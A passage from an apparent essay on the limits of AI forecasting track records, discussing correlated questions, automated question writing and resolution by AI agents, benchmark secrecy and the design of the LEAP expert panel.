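A record can also become outdated while forecasters are still building it. At ten questions a year, a record of 147 questions would go back to 2011, before the methods behind today's AI systems became dominant. Accuracy can change within a few years. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, crowds badly underestimated language models, but forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or progress may have become easier to predict for a while. If progress has since sped up, as METR found at Anthropic,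 the good record from 2025 may already be a poor guide to the next year.

Forecasts can also influence what happens. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, became a target for the chip industry. Gordon Moore said that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep that pace. A forecast of this kind is accurate partly because people worked to meet it. In AI, predictions of rapid progress may attract the money that makes it possible, and a warning that leads to better safeguards may look like a false alarm.

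### What the proposed remedies would fix

The most obvious remedy is to ask many more questions that resolve within weeks or months. This would shorten the wait for feedback and enlarge the sample, but the questions also need to be spread out over time. Suppose 200 questions have a correlation of 0.1 between any two that resolve in the same year and none between different years. If all 200 resolve in one year, they provide about as much evidence as ten independent questions. If 20 resolve in each of ten years, they provide about as much as 69. But a ten-year record includes forecasts about AI systems that are long out of date, so it is hard to get evidence that is both sufficient and recent. Results on short-term questions also reveal little about whether someone can forecast when human-level AI will arrive.

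Writing and resolving thousands of questions by hand would be expensive, so Bosse and colleagues had AI agents do both. The agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, wrote 14,073 questions, and kept 1,499 after checking quality and removing duplicates. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the question when their answers differed.

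A human check of 100 questions suggested that about 4% needed annulling, compared with 8% on Metaculus, and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. The 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate may be no lower than Metaculus's. The questions also all resolved within about three months, which left less time for problems to arise. Expert forecasters reviewed a separate sample of 149 questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

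This method could prevent backlogs like the one on Metaculus and largely solve the problem of small samples. About 29% of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 29% would have scored about 0.207, the same as the Metaculus crowd's score on AI. The best AI system scored 0.134. With nearly 1,500 questions, a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The AI systems' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, which was too high, as the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were in 2021.

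Automation still leaves some sources of error. The agents sometimes accepted search results without checking them, and they had trouble with databases that require filling in a form. Gemini 3 Pro was both the main judge and the best-scoring forecaster. If it misread the same kind of evidence in both roles, its score would be too good. However, the human check found too few wrong answers for this to explain much of its lead.

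The larger limitation is that the question set had no AI category. Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics, such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes, and they suggest AI development for future sets. But the outcomes of a thousand AI questions over three months would be much more correlated than those of a thousand questions spread over hurricanes and court cases, so the AI questions would add less information.

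Organisers can score every forecast at a set point, such as six months before the deadline, so that nobody can improve their average with easy forecasts in the final week and two platforms can compare results at the same distance from the outcome. They can also wait until the deadline before scoring any question in the set, so that early successes don't distort the record. Bosse and colleagues saved the research their agents had gathered in October 2025 so that a model released later could forecast from the same information. These measures don't make the sample larger or stop a company from changing its benchmark.

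The RAND review recommends addressing changes in benchmarks through independent testing, with secret questions and regular updates. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers. Regular updates keep a test from becoming too easy, but they can also repeat OSWorld's problem, because scores on the new and old tasks may not mean the same thing. Testers could reduce this problem by running older models on each new version.

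For opinion-based questions, titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely they think rapid progress is, then asking separately how the panel will vote. The first answer can't be scored, but it would show what the experts believe, and the second would show how well they predict their colleagues. Asking both would prevent the confusion in LEAP's first wave but make the survey longer.

Repeated panels such as LEAP can show whether the same people improve with feedback, which is hard to learn from platforms where the crowd keeps changing. They also show when forecasters change their minds. But panel members all forecast the same few developments, so adding members doesn't add independent outcomes, and the people who stay for years may differ from those who drop out. The panel also has to last long enough for its questions to resolve. LEAP's organisers plan monthly surveys through 2028,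 but its scenario question depends on a panel vote at the end of 2030.
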